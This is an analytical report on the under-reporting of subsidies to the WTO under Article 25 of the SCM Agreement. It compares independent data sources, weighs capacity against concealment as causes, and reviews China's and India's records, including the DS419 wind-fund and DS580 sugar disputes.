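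Simon Evenett, the economist who founded Global Trade Alert, describes another use for such data in the slides for *Corporate Subsidies & Global Trade Rules* (2025), which is to find out how much trade and investment might be influenced by subsidies. A count of measures can help with this even when the amounts are unknown. Jägerstedt linked the entries to trade statistics and found that only 17.5 per cent of exports from China, the EU and the United States were in products that no recorded measure covered. But the calculation counts all exports of a product as covered if any measure applies to it, so a grant to one small producer means that every other producer's exports are counted too. It gives an upper limit on the trade affected and does not measure how strongly subsidies affected it.

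The Global Trade Alert database may still be more useful than the OECD's for checking a particular notification, because its entries give each measure's title, responsible authority and dates, which an official from another government could look up in the notification. Matching the two would take some judgement, because the notification might list a broad programme where the database lists individual awards. The database also has gaps, because it does not automatically include what governments notify to the WTO.

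### The EU's state aid records

The EU offers the best material for checking notifications, because its member states must report much of their support to companies under EU law as well as to the WTO. EU law generally prohibits state aid that favours certain companies or products and could distort competition and trade between member states. A government normally needs the Commission's approval before it pays such aid. Some categories, such as regional aid and aid for research or environmental protection, are exempt from individual approval, but governments must still record them in a public database.

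Governments compile these records themselves, so they are not independent estimates in the way the OECD's are. But the Commission, which receives the records, can forbid aid and order companies to repay aid they received unlawfully. This gives governments a stronger reason to report aid to the Commission than to the SCM Committee.

Someone could check Poland's section of the EU notification, for example, by listing the Polish schemes in the state aid records and looking for each one. Several kinds of mismatch would be innocent:

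- State aid rules cover services, so a grant to a theatre or a broadband operator may appear in the EU records without belonging in a WTO notification.
- Very small amounts are missing from the EU records. In 2023 the exemption covered aid below €200,000 per company over three years. The SCM Agreement's duty to notify has no such minimum.
- The EU's notification also includes programmes run at EU level, which are not aid from any one member state.
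- For a cheap loan, the EU records may show only the "aid element", meaning the value of the benefit, while the notification may show the sum lent.

A manufacturing scheme that still had no match after these adjustments would be a good subject for a question under Article 25.8. Jägerstedt describes both sources but does not compare their totals, and the mismatches above make comparing individual schemes more informative than comparing totals. Most WTO members publish no comparable records, so this check is possible mainly for governments that already disclose a lot.

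### The joint paper and the shared platform

The IMF, OECD, World Bank and WTO reviewed all this evidence in a joint 2022 paper and concluded that information on subsidies was weak overall. They found that researchers knew more about the number of subsidies than about their size. Agriculture was the exception, because the OECD has published estimates since the 1980s. It estimated support from public budgets at $447 billion a year for 2018–20. For industry, the four organisations attributed the lack of evidence partly to how little governments disclose in their budgets and WTO notifications.

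They reported an "ongoing debate" over the accuracy of notifications and did not estimate how much was missing. In the notifications they used, Australia, Canada, China, the EU, India and the United States all listed many programmes of states, provinces or similar bodies for 2018. The OECD noted in the 2026 report accompanying its database that other notifications have omitted such subsidies, and attributed this to disagreement about what the SCM Agreement's definition covers.

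The joint paper also shows how estimates can lose their qualifications when people repeat them. It says that aluminium firms received at least $8 billion a year in cheap loans. In the original study, the lowest estimate was $7.5 billion over five years, or $1.5 billion a year. The $8 billion figure matches the study's middle estimate, which assumes a higher benchmark. Comparing notified loans with that figure instead of the lowest estimate would make the gap more than five times as large.

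Some critics objected to the joint paper's purpose. D. Ravi Kanth reported on its launch for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. His report, *IMF, WB, WTO & OECD advance their agenda on industrial subsidies* (2022), presented the work as the pursuit of an agenda and called the distortions that the organisations attributed to subsidies "alleged". The joint paper states that it does not advocate particular outcomes, but it also says that better information and stronger rules should reduce the use of harmful subsidies. Governments that rely on industrial policy may therefore not accept its sources as neutral. Jägerstedt praises the OECD's method but has a similar reservation, describing it as having broad legitimacy "at least among OECD economies", which do not include China.

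In May 2023 the four organisations opened the Joint Subsidy Platform, a website meant to make information on the nature, size and economic effects of subsidies easier to find. Their leaders said its initial contribution would be transparency and promised to identify the most serious gaps in the data (IMF, 2023). The platform does not require governments to report anything more. It can bring existing sources together, but a count of measures, a saving on interest and a budget figure are still not comparable.

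Halle and Wolfe, who study trade policy, argued that governments notify fewer fossil fuel subsidies than they should. To help fill the gaps, they designed a template that non-governmental organisations could use to submit "third-party notifications" based on public sources. These would have roughly the same form as the official notifications, which would remove some of the difficulty of comparing the two. The template would not settle disputes about definitions, which Halle and Wolfe also name as an obstacle in this field.

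### Whether a gap shows concealment

The joint paper's figures for 306 large manufacturers show how much of an estimate can depend on disputed definitions. Between 2014 and 2018 the firms received $48 billion in grants, $108 billion in tax concessions and, on the reading above, $66 billion in savings on cheap loans. Only about a fifth of the total was in grants, the category where a government would usually find it hardest to deny making a financial contribution.

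Nearly half consisted of tax concessions, some of which may be open to any company that invests or does research and so fall outside the duty to notify. The remaining 30 per cent came from loans, where governments can dispute both the benchmark and the status of the bank. A large gap between this estimate and the notified amounts could therefore exist even if every government had reported honestly. The estimate also omits cheap land, energy and equity, and all smaller firms, so the notifications could be incomplete even if the gap were small.

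"Concealment" is also a poor description when the evidence comes from public documents. Nearly all of Global Trade Alert's entries rest on official sources, so if a measure appears there but not in a notification, the government had usually already announced it. The OECD's evidence is often public too. For example, State Power Investment Corporation told investors in a 2016 bond prospectus that it received loans from state banks at rates below the benchmark. Failure to notify such measures is weak evidence of an intention to deceive, though it may still break Article 25 and still leaves other governments to search through prospectuses in several languages.

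Some governments may still be withholding information deliberately. The OECD's 2025 paper attributed the lack of data partly to the "unwillingness" of some governments to disclose their measures and costs. Stronger evidence of intent would be a government leaving a grant to a single manufacturer out of its notification, then denying the grant when another member asked about it. Identifying such cases requires knowing how governments respond when challenged, and no database records their responses.

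Another possible warning sign is that information that used to be public has disappeared. The OECD reported in 2026 that many Chinese companies which once listed their government grants individually now give only a total. Several large state-owned aerospace and defence groups no longer put their financial statements online, and the OECD could make no estimate for Chinese aerospace firms in 2024. Some Russian manufacturers have also stopped publishing accounts since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, citing a 2023 law. A wish to hide subsidies could explain some of these changes, but so could military secrecy or fear of sanctions. The OECD's estimates are independent of government notifications but still depend on accounts that a government can allow or instruct companies to withhold.

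Disclosure has improved elsewhere. Italy has required companies since 2017 to publish what they receive from Italian authorities, and American accounting rules have required companies to disclose government assistance since 2021. These rules let the OECD see more of the subsidies in countries that were already fairly open, while it sees less of those in China and Russia. If this continues, its estimates will increasingly understate support in the countries where other governments most need an alternative to the official figures.

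## Studies of why governments do not report

A government that does not report its subsidies may be unable to, or it may be unwilling. CSIS's *Transparency at the WTO*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, allows for both and does not choose between them. The Secretariat's counts cannot settle the matter, so researchers have compared members that report with members that don't, and have asked trade officials for their reasons. They have come up with five main explanations, and more than one can be true of the same government:

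- It has too few officials, too little data, or nobody free to write the report in English, French or Spanish, the WTO's official languages.
- Its trade ministry depends for the information on other ministries, provinces and towns, which may not cooperate.
- Its officials do not know which measures count.
- It fears criticism or a legal challenge if rivals learn what it pays.
- It sees that others do not report, or that a regional rival is leaving out the same kind of subsidy.

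### Which governments report

Karlas and Parízek (2019) published the first systematic statistical study of the problem, *Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization*. They measured how far each member had met its one-time and regular notification duties between 1995 and 2014, under a system of around 170 notifications. Compliance ranged from well above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent. They tested five explanations based on states' trade policy preferences and institutions, and found support for four. Administrative capacity and membership of international organisations stood out, and compliance rose strongly with the size of a member's economy.

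The finding on size fits the capacity explanation, because a large economy usually has a large civil service. But a large economy also has trading partners who care what it does. Bown and Hoekman (2008), in *Developing Countries and Enforcement of Trade Agreements*, observed that other members rarely bring disputes against poor countries, and attributed this to weak incentives to enforce the rules against small and poor members. A small state may therefore fail to report because it lacks staff or because nobody will complain, and either reason would produce the same correlation between size and compliance.

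Membership of international organisations is just as hard to interpret. A government that belongs to many of them gets practice at filling in their forms, but whatever led it to join, such as an outward-looking foreign ministry, may also lead it to report its subsidies.

The finding on size is evidence against fear of exposure as the main reason governments send nothing. If it were the main reason, the biggest economies should report least, because they have the most subsidies to expose, but they comply best. Their compliance is little evidence that their reports are complete, because a government can file on time and leave out whatever worries it. Most of the 170 notifications also have nothing to do with subsidies, so the pattern for subsidy reports alone may differ from the average.

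Governments fail to report in other fields too. In *Is World Trade Organization Information Good Enough?*, Wolfe cites a study of economic data that the World Bank gathers from governments through other international organisations. In one series on inflation, a quarter of the possible observations were missing because governments had not supplied them. Nobody can start a trade dispute over an inflation figure, so some WTO notifications would probably be missing even if no government minded its rivals reading them.

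### Who has to write the report

Robert Wolfe, a Canadian political scientist, has produced much of the qualitative work on notifications, some of it with Terry Collins-Williams, a former Canadian trade negotiator. Their paper *Transparency as a trade policy tool* (Collins-Williams and Wolfe 2010) studies the SCM Agreement in detail and compares it with other areas of WTO work. *Transparency as a Tool for Subsidy Reform*, their brief for the Canadian think tank IISD, says that some members lack the resources to report subsidies, while others struggle to coordinate within government or lack authority over the bodies that pay them. It adds that some federations had never notified any subsidy granted below the national level.

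Several federations do list such programmes, so that last obstacle can be overcome, but a national trade ministry can seldom order a province to disclose its accounts.

Wolfe's later paper draws on confidential interviews in Geneva and Paris. It reports the range of explanations officials gave, without attributing them to particular officials or counting how many gave each one. Its most useful evidence is a comparison between committees. Members must also notify changes in their rules on food safety and on animal and plant health, and they do this much better than they report subsidies. The agency that writes such a rule usually also notifies it, sends its own experts to Geneva to discuss it, and relies on other countries' notifications. Delegates to the subsidies committee, by contrast, typically report to treasuries, while other ministries and local governments run many of the programmes.

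The same governments take part in both committees, so a general shortage of officials cannot explain the whole difference. Unlike subsidy notifications, food safety notifications have a well-defined subject, describe a change of policy rather than its effects on trade, and give the people who prepare them something in return. The comparison cannot show which of these differences matters most.

Wolfe also summarises research by Henry Gao, a trade lawyer, on how China's bureaucracy handles its WTO transparency duties. Gao found that the central government did better than local governments, and the trade ministry better than most other ministries. Other agencies, especially those that outrank the trade ministry, such as the Ministry of Finance, sometimes saw its requests for information as an attempt to grab power. Many officials, particularly local ones, did not know the WTO rules or had never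 considered that their work affected trade. Those who did know the rules put substance before procedure and often neglected duties that benefited only foreigners, such as translation.

On this account, a subsidy can go unreported even though no one decided to hide it. The trade ministry misses the deadline because the finance ministry does not answer its request for information. Wolfe thinks Gao's findings may apply to many developing countries. They may well apply to some rich countries too, since ministries can be rivals there as well.

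### Uncertainty about what to report

An official who has the information still has to decide what belongs in the report. In *Bringing a fisheries subsidies agreement to life*, slides for a Geneva meeting, Wolfe (2019) points to two difficulties in Article 25. Officials must understand what "specific" has come to mean in WTO law, which differs from what an economist would mean. They must also supply statistics that let others judge the trade effects, which requires understanding other members' trade patterns as well as their own.

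In July 2017 the European Union proposed that the WTO should presume that a subsidy breaks its rules if the member has not notified it. Most delegations replied that this went too far, and their objections included the same difficulty, that members disagree about which subsidies are specific. This argument suited governments that did not want to report, but the steelmaker's loan in the previous section shows that it had some basis.

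Farm subsidies offer a partial test. They can be as embarrassing as industrial subsidies, and members have fought bitter disputes over them, yet governments have reported them somewhat better. One reason may be that each member's commitments on farm support already spell out what it must notify, so officials don't have to judge whether a subsidy is specific. In his slides, Wolfe instead stresses that agriculture experts review the farm notifications in their own committee. Agriculture got clearer definitions and better-informed readers at the same time, and nobody has separated their effects.

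*Can Informal Law Discipline Subsidies?* (Shaffer, Wolfe and Le, 2015) examines export credits, shipbuilding, fisheries and fossil fuels to see when governments can restrain subsidies without a binding ruling. It argues that governments need forums where they can discuss definitions, produce information about who subsidises what, argue over whether a given measure fits the definition, and consider a remedy. If this is right, a better notification form would not be enough to fix the notifications. Officials also need somewhere to argue about doubtful cases, and a reason to expect that someone will use the answer.

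### Fear of exposure

The IISD brief reports that governments seem to fear that the detail required in a subsidy notification will incriminate them. Article 25.7 removes only part of this fear, because a rival can still use a notification as a starting point for investigating the subsidy.

Wolfe doubts that notifying a subsidy carries a great risk of a dispute. In 2018 he was testing the hypothesis that notified measures, especially those a committee then discusses, rarely end in one. A colleague who looked across all WTO agreements had found that 13 members made only a handful of fish-related notifications in 2015. As far as they knew, none had led to a dispute. Wolfe knew of only one dispute over fisheries subsidies, which China and the United States had settled by agreement. He also pointed out that litigation is expensive and that at any time there are many more violations than even a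 large country can afford to pursue.

This is reassuring only if the notified measures resemble the ones governments leave out. If officials notify the measures they think are safe and omit those that might cause trouble, notified measures would rarely end in disputes even if notifying the omitted ones would be very risky. A handful of cases also shows little, because disputes over any single measure are rare.

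Germany's record makes it harder to blame incomplete notifications on weak administration, since few governments have more capable civil servants. According to an editor's note to the IISD brief, a 2008 study for the Global Subsidies Initiative found that the German federal government had been reporting perhaps less than 20 per cent of the subsidies that belonged in its notifications. The study does not show that Germany was hiding anything, because German officials may have read the duty to notify more narrowly than the researchers did. The study applied a reporting template that the Initiative had itself proposed, and in IISD's *Blowing the whistle on poor subsidy notifications at the WTO* the researchers described the duty as very broad, covering benefits however small.

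### What late governments say, and whether help works

By 2012 the chair of the SCM Committee had begun reading out the names of members whose notifications were late. The filing rate did not improve, so the chair invited those members to explain why they were late. Those invited in April 2012 included China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and the European Union (on behalf of Austria and Greece). Late members gave reasons that included technical problems, limited capacity and trouble with coordination.

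Such statements are weak evidence, because no delegate will tell the Committee that their government wants to hide its subsidies from competitors. Limited capacity is also a more plausible excuse from Nigeria than from China. Difficulty with coordination is a plausible excuse from almost any government, and it is consistent with what Gao found by other means.

Members made similar points in November 2017, when the Council for Trade in Goods discussed an American proposal to penalise missing notifications. All 29 members who spoke, counting the EU as one, favoured better compliance, but several objected that penalties would hurt governments that were genuinely struggling. They added that some requirements were too technical and that the authorities responsible for reporting did not fully understand them. *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO and the US November 2018* (2019), a paper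 from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also describes the existing duties as burdensome.

If governments fail to report because they lack capacity, training should help. The Secretariat has offered training for years, but there seems to be no published evaluation of whether members that received it went on to file more often than similar members that did not.

Eighty members still had not filed for the 2021 round in April 2026, almost five years after the deadline, according to World Trade Scanner. For the 2011 round, 57 were missing after a little over five years, so fewer late members now seem to catch up. Training may still have helped the members that took part. The 2021 round also followed the first year of the pandemic, when governments had much new support to report and other work to do.

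The Secretariat has had more success with tariffs. When a member fails to report its tariffs or import figures, the staff can collect them from official sources and, once the member approves, add them to the WTO's database. Wolfe considers this a good example for some other notifications, but the method works best for facts and copies of laws. The more a government has to interpret or justify in a report, the harder it is for anyone else to draft it, and a subsidy notification requires a lot of interpretation.

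### A simple model of the decision

A government has a reason to report if the cost of filing plus the expected cost of exposure is less than the expected cost of silence:

F + (p₁ − p₀) × L < S

F is the cost of preparing the notification. L is what the government would lose if a rival successfully challenged the subsidy. The chance of a successful challenge is p₁ if the government reports and p₀ if it does not, so reporting adds an expected loss of (p₁ − p₀)L. S is the expected harm to the government from not reporting, such as awkward questions, diplomatic pressure and a poorer reputation.

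Suppose a small state has no subsidies and a large state has one big subsidy that its rivals would contest. The figures here are invented. Reporting the subsidy would raise the large state's risk of a successful challenge from 5 to 8 per cent. Losing would cost it $1 billion, so reporting would add $30 million to its expected losses.

| | Small state, no subsidies | Large state, contested subsidy |
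|---|---|---|
| Cost of filing | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Expected cost of exposure | 0 | $30 million |
| Total cost of reporting | $10,000 | $32 million |
| Expected cost of silence | $2,000 | $10 million |
| Cheaper choice | Silence | Silence |

The small state would need to send only a nil notification. Its $10,000 pays for an official to check with every ministry that there is nothing to report. The state would report if the Secretariat's help cut this cost to $1,000, or if it were certain to face a $20,000 penalty for not reporting. A promise not to use notifications as evidence would not affect its decision, because it has nothing to disclose.

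The large state would not report even if someone else drafted its whole notification for free, because exposure alone costs it three times as much as not reporting. The $20,000 penalty would not change its decision either. It would report only if the cost of exposure fell, or the cost of not reporting rose, by more than $22 million.

In practice most large economies do file, but a government has a third option besides full reporting and silence. It can send a notification that omits the contested subsidy. The first column of figures below shows the large state's three options when others would probably not notice the omission, so its expected cost is only $1 million. In the second column, rivals already know most of the facts from company accounts or the press. Reporting then raises the risk of a successful challenge by only half a percentage point, while an omission is easy to spot and costs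 $8 million.

| Large state's options (total cost) | Subsidy little known | Subsidy widely known |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything | $32 million | $7 million |
| Report, but omit the contested subsidy | $3 million | $10 million |
| Send nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

When a subsidy is little known, an incomplete report harms the government far less than its other options. This would explain why some large economies file regularly while other members complain about what their filings contain. A full report becomes the least harmful option once the subsidy is widely known. Independent information therefore fills gaps in the notifications and can also make an honest notification less damaging to the government, because there is less left to hide.

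The cost of not reporting also depends on what other governments do. When 93 members have not reported, the small state attracts little attention, so not reporting costs it only $2,000. If it were one of five, the chair and half the delegations would be asking about it, and the cost might be $15,000, enough to make it report. Both widespread reporting and widespread failure to report can therefore sustain themselves. This may be why the chair achieved so little by reading out a long list of names. But no study has measured how much governments respond to each other's failure to report.

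The model treats a government as a single decision-maker, and Gao's account of China shows the limits of that assumption. A trade ministry may want to report but fail to get the figures from another ministry that faces no consequences if the report is never made. The model also leaves out anything a government gains by reporting. Wolfe argues that a government's first reason to notify is to learn about its own policies, and that officials who learn nothing from notifying will see it only as a burden. If the small state's finance minister wanted a list of subsidies anyway, the notification would take almost no extra work.

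### Telling the causes apart

Hardly anyone disputes that small administrations find the reports difficult. People disagree about how much other causes contribute, which affects the remedy they favour. The governments that proposed penalties assumed that many members could report if they had to. Wolfe states flatly in his slides that punishment won't help. That claim seems too strong for a state that is merely indifferent, like the small one in the example, but it may be right for a government whose ministries won't share information.

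Researchers cannot determine why governments do not report by looking only at which ones do, because large economies have more officials, more subsidies and more critics at once. Better evidence would come from cases where one of these factors changed while the others stayed much the same.

One such change occurred in December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals. A government that lost a dispute could then block the ruling by appealing to a body that could not act. This made revealing a subsidy less risky, so if fear of disputes had been keeping many governments from reporting, more of them should have reported afterwards. Yet 44 per cent of members had filed for the 2025 round by October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, compared with 46 per cent at the same stage of the 2015 round. This counts against fear of disputes as a major cause of missing notifications.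 The evidence is not decisive, because governments could still impose countervailing duties without a WTO ruling, and failing to report may also have become less risky.

Training would be easier to test. Governments that accept a workshop invitation are probably more willing to report than those that ignore it, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate the workshop's effect. If more governments asked for help with drafting than the Secretariat could assist in one year, it could choose at random which to help first and compare their filings at the next deadline with those of the governments still waiting.

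## What happened when other members challenged a missing report

A government that fails to report its subsidies faces few consequences if nobody notices. Other members can put pressure on it by asking written questions, counter-notifying subsidies they have found themselves, or starting a dispute. The United States has tried all three on China, so China's record is a good test of what such pressure can achieve. India's record offers a comparison, because the United States counter-notified subsidies in both countries on the same day.

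### China's filings before and after October 2011

China joined the WTO in 2001 and sent its first subsidy notification in 2006, for the years 2001–04. The US and several other members expressed serious concern that it was incomplete. They then repeatedly asked China to report its subsidies for later years, but China sent no further notification for five years.

On 6 October 2011 the US counter-notified Chinese subsidies in a document that the WTO circulated as *Request from the United States to China* (2011). Ron Kirk, the US Trade Representative, said the document listed nearly 200 subsidy programmes, according to AFP's *US seeks WTO action on China, India subsidies* (2011). Most entries give the measure's title, issuing authority and document number. The US promised to give the Secretariat copies of the measures so that other governments could read them.

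China then submitted its second notification before the end of 2011. *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2025) gives the year, and the American document shows that the notification had not arrived by 6 October. The table measures lateness from the deadline for each two-year round.

| China filed in | Subsidies covered | How late | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–04 | 6 to 18 months for the latest years | Local subsidies, among others |
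| Late 2011 | 2005–08 | Over 4 years for 2005–06, over 2 years for 2007–08 | Local subsidies; everything after 2008 |
| 2015 | 2009–14 | 3½ to 4½ years for 2009–10 | Local subsidies |
| 2018, then every two years | 2015 onwards | 6 to 18 months in 2018 | Indirect support, such as cheap inputs from state-owned firms |

The timing suggests that the counter-notification led China to file sooner. China had probably already started the work, because twelve weeks is very little time to collect details of four years of programmes from other ministries. The new filing still left China behind, since it stopped at 2008 and the report for 2009–10 was already overdue. In April 2012 the Committee's chair named China among the late members, and China did not report on the missing years until 2015.

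China also added to its old reports. The agenda for an April 2017 meeting of the WTO's *Committee on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2017) lists supplements to China's earlier filings, and a later WTO agenda shows that they covered seven rounds, from 2003 to 2015. China began to report local subsidies around this time, after a request from the EU, although Xiang and colleagues give dates for the change that range from 2015 to 2018.

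The change made the notifications much longer. They describe 109 central programmes active in 2014 and 446 programmes, mostly local, active in 2022. The change added much less to the total money reported, because the average central programme has about fifty times the budget of the average local one.

The US wanted China to notify the measures on the US list, and by the US account China did not notify most of them. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) described continued pressure on China to notify "hundreds of unreported subsidies" from earlier counter-notifications. It also reported a third counter-notification, on industries China had chosen as strategic. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2017) put the total at more than 400 measures, in industries including steel, aluminium, semiconductors and textiles.

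These totals overstate the number of separate programmes. In the 2011 list, 83 entries are local measures that carried out one central initiative to promote "famous export brands". A government that reports by programme could reasonably cover all 83 in a single entry. By the time of the list, China had repealed these measures or let them expire, after the US, Mexico and Guatemala started disputes over them in 2008. It still owed a report for the years when they were in force, but other members no longer had much use for one.

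### Checking China's reports against American investigations

China's later filings may be fuller than the American complaints suggest. Xiang and colleagues compared them with 3,559 mentions of subsidies in US countervailing-duty investigations of Chinese firms. After they set aside vague entries, about 80 per cent of the mentions matched something China had notified. The unmatched mentions did not cluster in industries with heavy research spending or many state-owned firms, which is where one might expect them if China were hiding support for strategic sectors.

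In another check, a search of a Chinese legal database for tax concessions introduced in 2021 found twelve that clearly belonged in the notification, and China had reported them all.

The 80 per cent figure counts mentions, so a programme that comes up in thirty investigations counts thirty times. It therefore does not measure the share of its subsidies that China reports. Prominent programmes probably come up most often, and they are also the hardest to leave out of a report. A subsidy seems to count as matched even if China reported it years late.

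Export credits were the most common item without a match, followed by grants to firms for listing on a stock exchange and exemptions from stamp tax. Xiang and colleagues suggest that such measures may not be specific, but this is doubtful for export credits because the SCM Agreement treats any subsidy that depends on exporting as specific. An export credit that is cheaper than the market would provide therefore probably belongs in the report.

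Xiang and colleagues consulted officials at China's WTO mission, and their account is sympathetic to China. They attribute the early delays to limited capacity and unfamiliar procedures, and say China later set up special working groups to file on time. These problems plausibly explain why the first report was late, but they explain less convincingly why a government with China's resources then filed nothing for five years.

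They also defend China's practice of reporting broad programmes with few details. They argue that this reflects how China makes policy, through large central initiatives, and that readers can use the reference numbers in the notification to look up the implementing rules. But under the standard form, this information belongs in the notification itself, and a small trade ministry may have nobody who can read Chinese regulations.

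China now files on time, and other members complain less about whether it files than about what its filings could not show. Kanth's *WTO: China slams US tariffs* (2026) reports that the EU criticised "the scale and opacity of state interventions in China" at the Committee's April 2026 meeting. China replied that its manufacturers owe their strength to innovation, scale and open markets, and that no government could afford to sustain a sector of that size with subsidies. It also argued that the Committee was the wrong place to discuss "overcapacity", a term it considers undefined.

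### The wind power fund

Some challenges become disputes. In August 2008 China's finance ministry set up a fund for manufacturers of wind power equipment. Each grant was worth between $6.7 million and $22.5 million, and together they may have come to several hundred million dollars, according to *After U.S. Challenge, China Shuts Wind Energy Subsidy Fund*, a report in the American construction magazine ENR. The US government said the money went to firms that used Chinese parts instead of imported ones, a condition that WTO rules prohibit.

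China never notified the fund. The US learned of it while investigating China's green technology policies. It had opened the investigation in October 2010 after a petition from the United Steelworkers, a trade union, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *China Ends Wind Power Equipment Subsidies Challenged by the United States* (2011). The US said that such subsidies took "significant investigatory efforts" to uncover, in a statement that evwind.es, a wind industry news site, appears to have reprinted.

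The US requested consultations, the first formal step in a WTO dispute, on 22 December 2010 (case DS419). *Dispute Settlement DS419* (2013), a copy of the case summary on the Vietnamese trade-law website antidumping.vn, lists claims under Article 3 of the SCM Agreement, which prohibits the subsidy, and under four paragraphs of Article 25, which required China to report it. The two governments met on 16 February 2011, according to the legal news service Mondaq (2011). On 7 June the US announced that China had ended the fund.

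The dispute stopped the payments less than six months after the request, a quick success for the American complainants. But the case never reached a panel, so nobody ruled on the claim that China should have reported the fund. China still had not reported it by October, when the US put the fund on the counter-notification list and asked China to notify it.

Failing to report had also gained China time. Its report on subsidies in 2008 was due on 30 June 2009, almost eighteen months before the US requested consultations. China submitted it in late 2011, after the fund had closed. WTO rulings normally require a government to withdraw a subsidy but don't require it to pay for past harm, so a government that delays discovery can usually keep whatever the subsidy achieved in the meantime.

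China may not have given up much by closing the fund. Its turbine makers said losing the subsidies would have little impact, according to *China wind energy firms back subsidy move* (2011), though they had reason to appear not to need the money. The government could also close the fund without admitting it had broken any rule.

The US investigation produced 46 entries in the counter-notification, some of them general plans and laws rather than individual subsidies. By then the US had started a dispute over only one of them. Complainants choose cases in which the subsidy is clearly unlawful and a domestic industry or union wants action, and they add the missing report as a further claim. The US did the same in 2012, when it challenged Chinese export subsidies for cars and car parts and again alleged a breach of transparency obligations (USTR 2012).

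### India's unreported sugar subsidies

A panel did rule on missing notifications in a later dispute, over India's support for its sugar industry. Brazil, Australia and Guatemala had each complained, and the panel published its findings on 14 December 2021 in the WTO's *India – Measures Concerning Sugar and Sugarcane* (2021). Only Australia, in case DS580, added claims about notifications. Its claims involved two committees, because members report farm support to the Committee on Agriculture and specific subsidies to the SCM Committee.

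| Australia's claim | India's defence | The panel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| India had reported no support for sugarcane growers to the Committee on Agriculture since 1995–96 | The Agreement on Agriculture does not oblige members to notify, and the measures are not domestic support | Breach of Article 18.2 of that agreement |
| India had reported no sugar export subsidies to the same committee since 2009–10 | No duty to notify, and the measures are not subsidies | Breach of Article 18.2 |
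| India had stopped reporting support for sugar buffer stocks after the late 1990s | No duty to notify | Claim rejected, because Australia did not prove that the support had continued |
| India had not reported its sugar export subsidies to the SCM Committee | The measures are not subsidies | Breach of Articles 25.1 and 25.2 of the SCM Agreement |

On agriculture, India argued that Article 18 only lets the committee decide how to run its reviews, and that the committee's guidelines merely set out what members "should" report. The panel accepted that Article 18.2 might not be explicit. But the Article requires the committee to review members' compliance on the basis of their notifications, and the panel thought it made no sense to require that review while letting members withhold the information needed for it.

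India's only defence was that Australia had not proved that the subsidies existed. It did not dispute that Article 25 of the SCM Agreement is binding. The panel had already found that four schemes paid sugar mills on condition that they exported. Export subsidies automatically count as specific, so India had to notify them. The SCM Committee's records showed that India had never notified a sugar subsidy, and India did not claim otherwise. The panel therefore found, in only a few paragraphs, that India had breached Article 25.

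It could be brief because Australia had already proved that the measures were subsidies. When a government denies that a measure is a subsidy, a complainant must prove that it is one before anybody can enforce the duty to report it. By then the complainant has found most of the information that the report should have contained. Australia lacked that information for its buffer stock claim. It knew about the support from India's own notification for the late 1990s but could not show that the support continued. India's later failure to report, which was the breach Australia alleged, may also have made the breach harder to prove.

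The panel recommended that India withdraw the export subsidies within 120 days of the ruling's adoption, a period that allowed for the pandemic's effect on Indian government offices. But for the missing notifications, it made only the standard recommendation that India bring its measures into line with the rules. It set no deadline and did not specify which years India should report.

The 120-day period never began. India appealed on 24 December 2021, ten days after the panel published its findings, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS580*. The Appellate Body still had no judges to hear the case, as NDTV's *India Appeals Against WTO Dispute Panel Ruling On Sugar Subsidies* reported, so the findings do not bind India.

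India told WTO members that it fully complied with both agreements, according to the Third World Network. Its commerce ministry had already said that the ruling would have no impact, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *WTO Rules Against India's Sugar Export Subsidies and Domestic Price Support* (2021). The same report noted that, before the ruling, India had stopped paying export subsidies under one sugar programme for that season.

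The ruling therefore has no visible effect on what India reports, and in October 2026 the SCM Committee was still taking up overdue Indian notifications from earlier rounds. It may be of some help to future complainants because, as the sugar panel observed, panels can follow the reasoning of an earlier ruling under appeal if they find it persuasive. Another government that claims Article 18.2 is optional will have to answer this panel's reasoning, though it too could appeal.

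### Written questions and how often members answer

Most challenges go no further than a written question. The WTO notice for the special meeting of October 2024 lists 28 sets of questions about members' notifications for 2023, counting follow-ups separately, and replies to 20 of them.

| Questions from | Sets of questions | Replies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 8 |
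| United States | 2 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 28 | 20 |

The reply rate of 71 per cent is probably a minimum, because the notice came out eleven days before the meeting and some governments may have answered late. Brazil, Eswatini, Nepal, Norway, Türkiye, the US and Vanuatu each had one set unanswered. China had answered all but one of its six sets, a follow-up from the US. Poverty does not explain the pattern well, since Kenya had replied and Norway had not.

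A reply may not answer the question, so a count of replies does not show how many questions were answered. If a government asks again, that is some evidence that the first answers did not satisfy it. After its first questions about China's 2019 notification, the US sent a second set of follow-up questions. It also sent follow-up questions about the supplements to China's older notifications, and China replied to those questions.

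Other questions stay open for years. In October 2024 the agenda still listed unanswered US questions about Russia's 2019 notification. An earlier WTO agenda listed unanswered questions from the US and Türkiye about Gabon's notification for 2009. Article 25.9 requires governments to answer quickly, but the only consequence of ignoring a question is that it appears on the next agenda.

In this kind of review, members can question only what a government has filed. They can use Article 25.8 to ask about an unreported subsidy, but they first have to know that it exists. When Kenya sent one document covering sixteen rounds, the UK responded with a set of questions, apparently the first Kenya had ever received. For an official deciding whether to file after years of silence, the immediate result of filing may be more work.

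### Questions about American and European reports

China is not the only government whose reports other members question. The WTO gives the questions and replies about each member a running number, and the highest numbers on the October 2024 agenda show roughly how much correspondence each has attracted:

| Member | Highest document number |
|---|---|
| China | 134 |
| United States | 94 |
| European Union | 93 |
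| Japan | 87 |
| Canada | 80 |
| South Korea | 71 |
| Australia | 69 |

The document counts are only a rough guide, because the series start at different times and mix questions with replies. China has the most documents even though it joined later than the others. But the US and the EU together have more than China, and all the members in the table are large traders that file regularly, so the counts measure attention from other members more than wrongdoing.

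In the 2024 review, Australia and the UK both asked questions about the US notification. The US had answered the UK but not Australia. The EU had received one question, from Australia, and had answered it.

The American reports also have gaps. Xiang and colleagues found that the US left a larger share of the form's mandatory questions unanswered in its 2023 notification than any other major economy. They also cite Navarra's finding that the US substantially underreported its subsidies, but they advise caution because Navarra measured subsidies differently from the WTO. The study of Germany's reports described in the previous section pointed to a similar problem within the EU.

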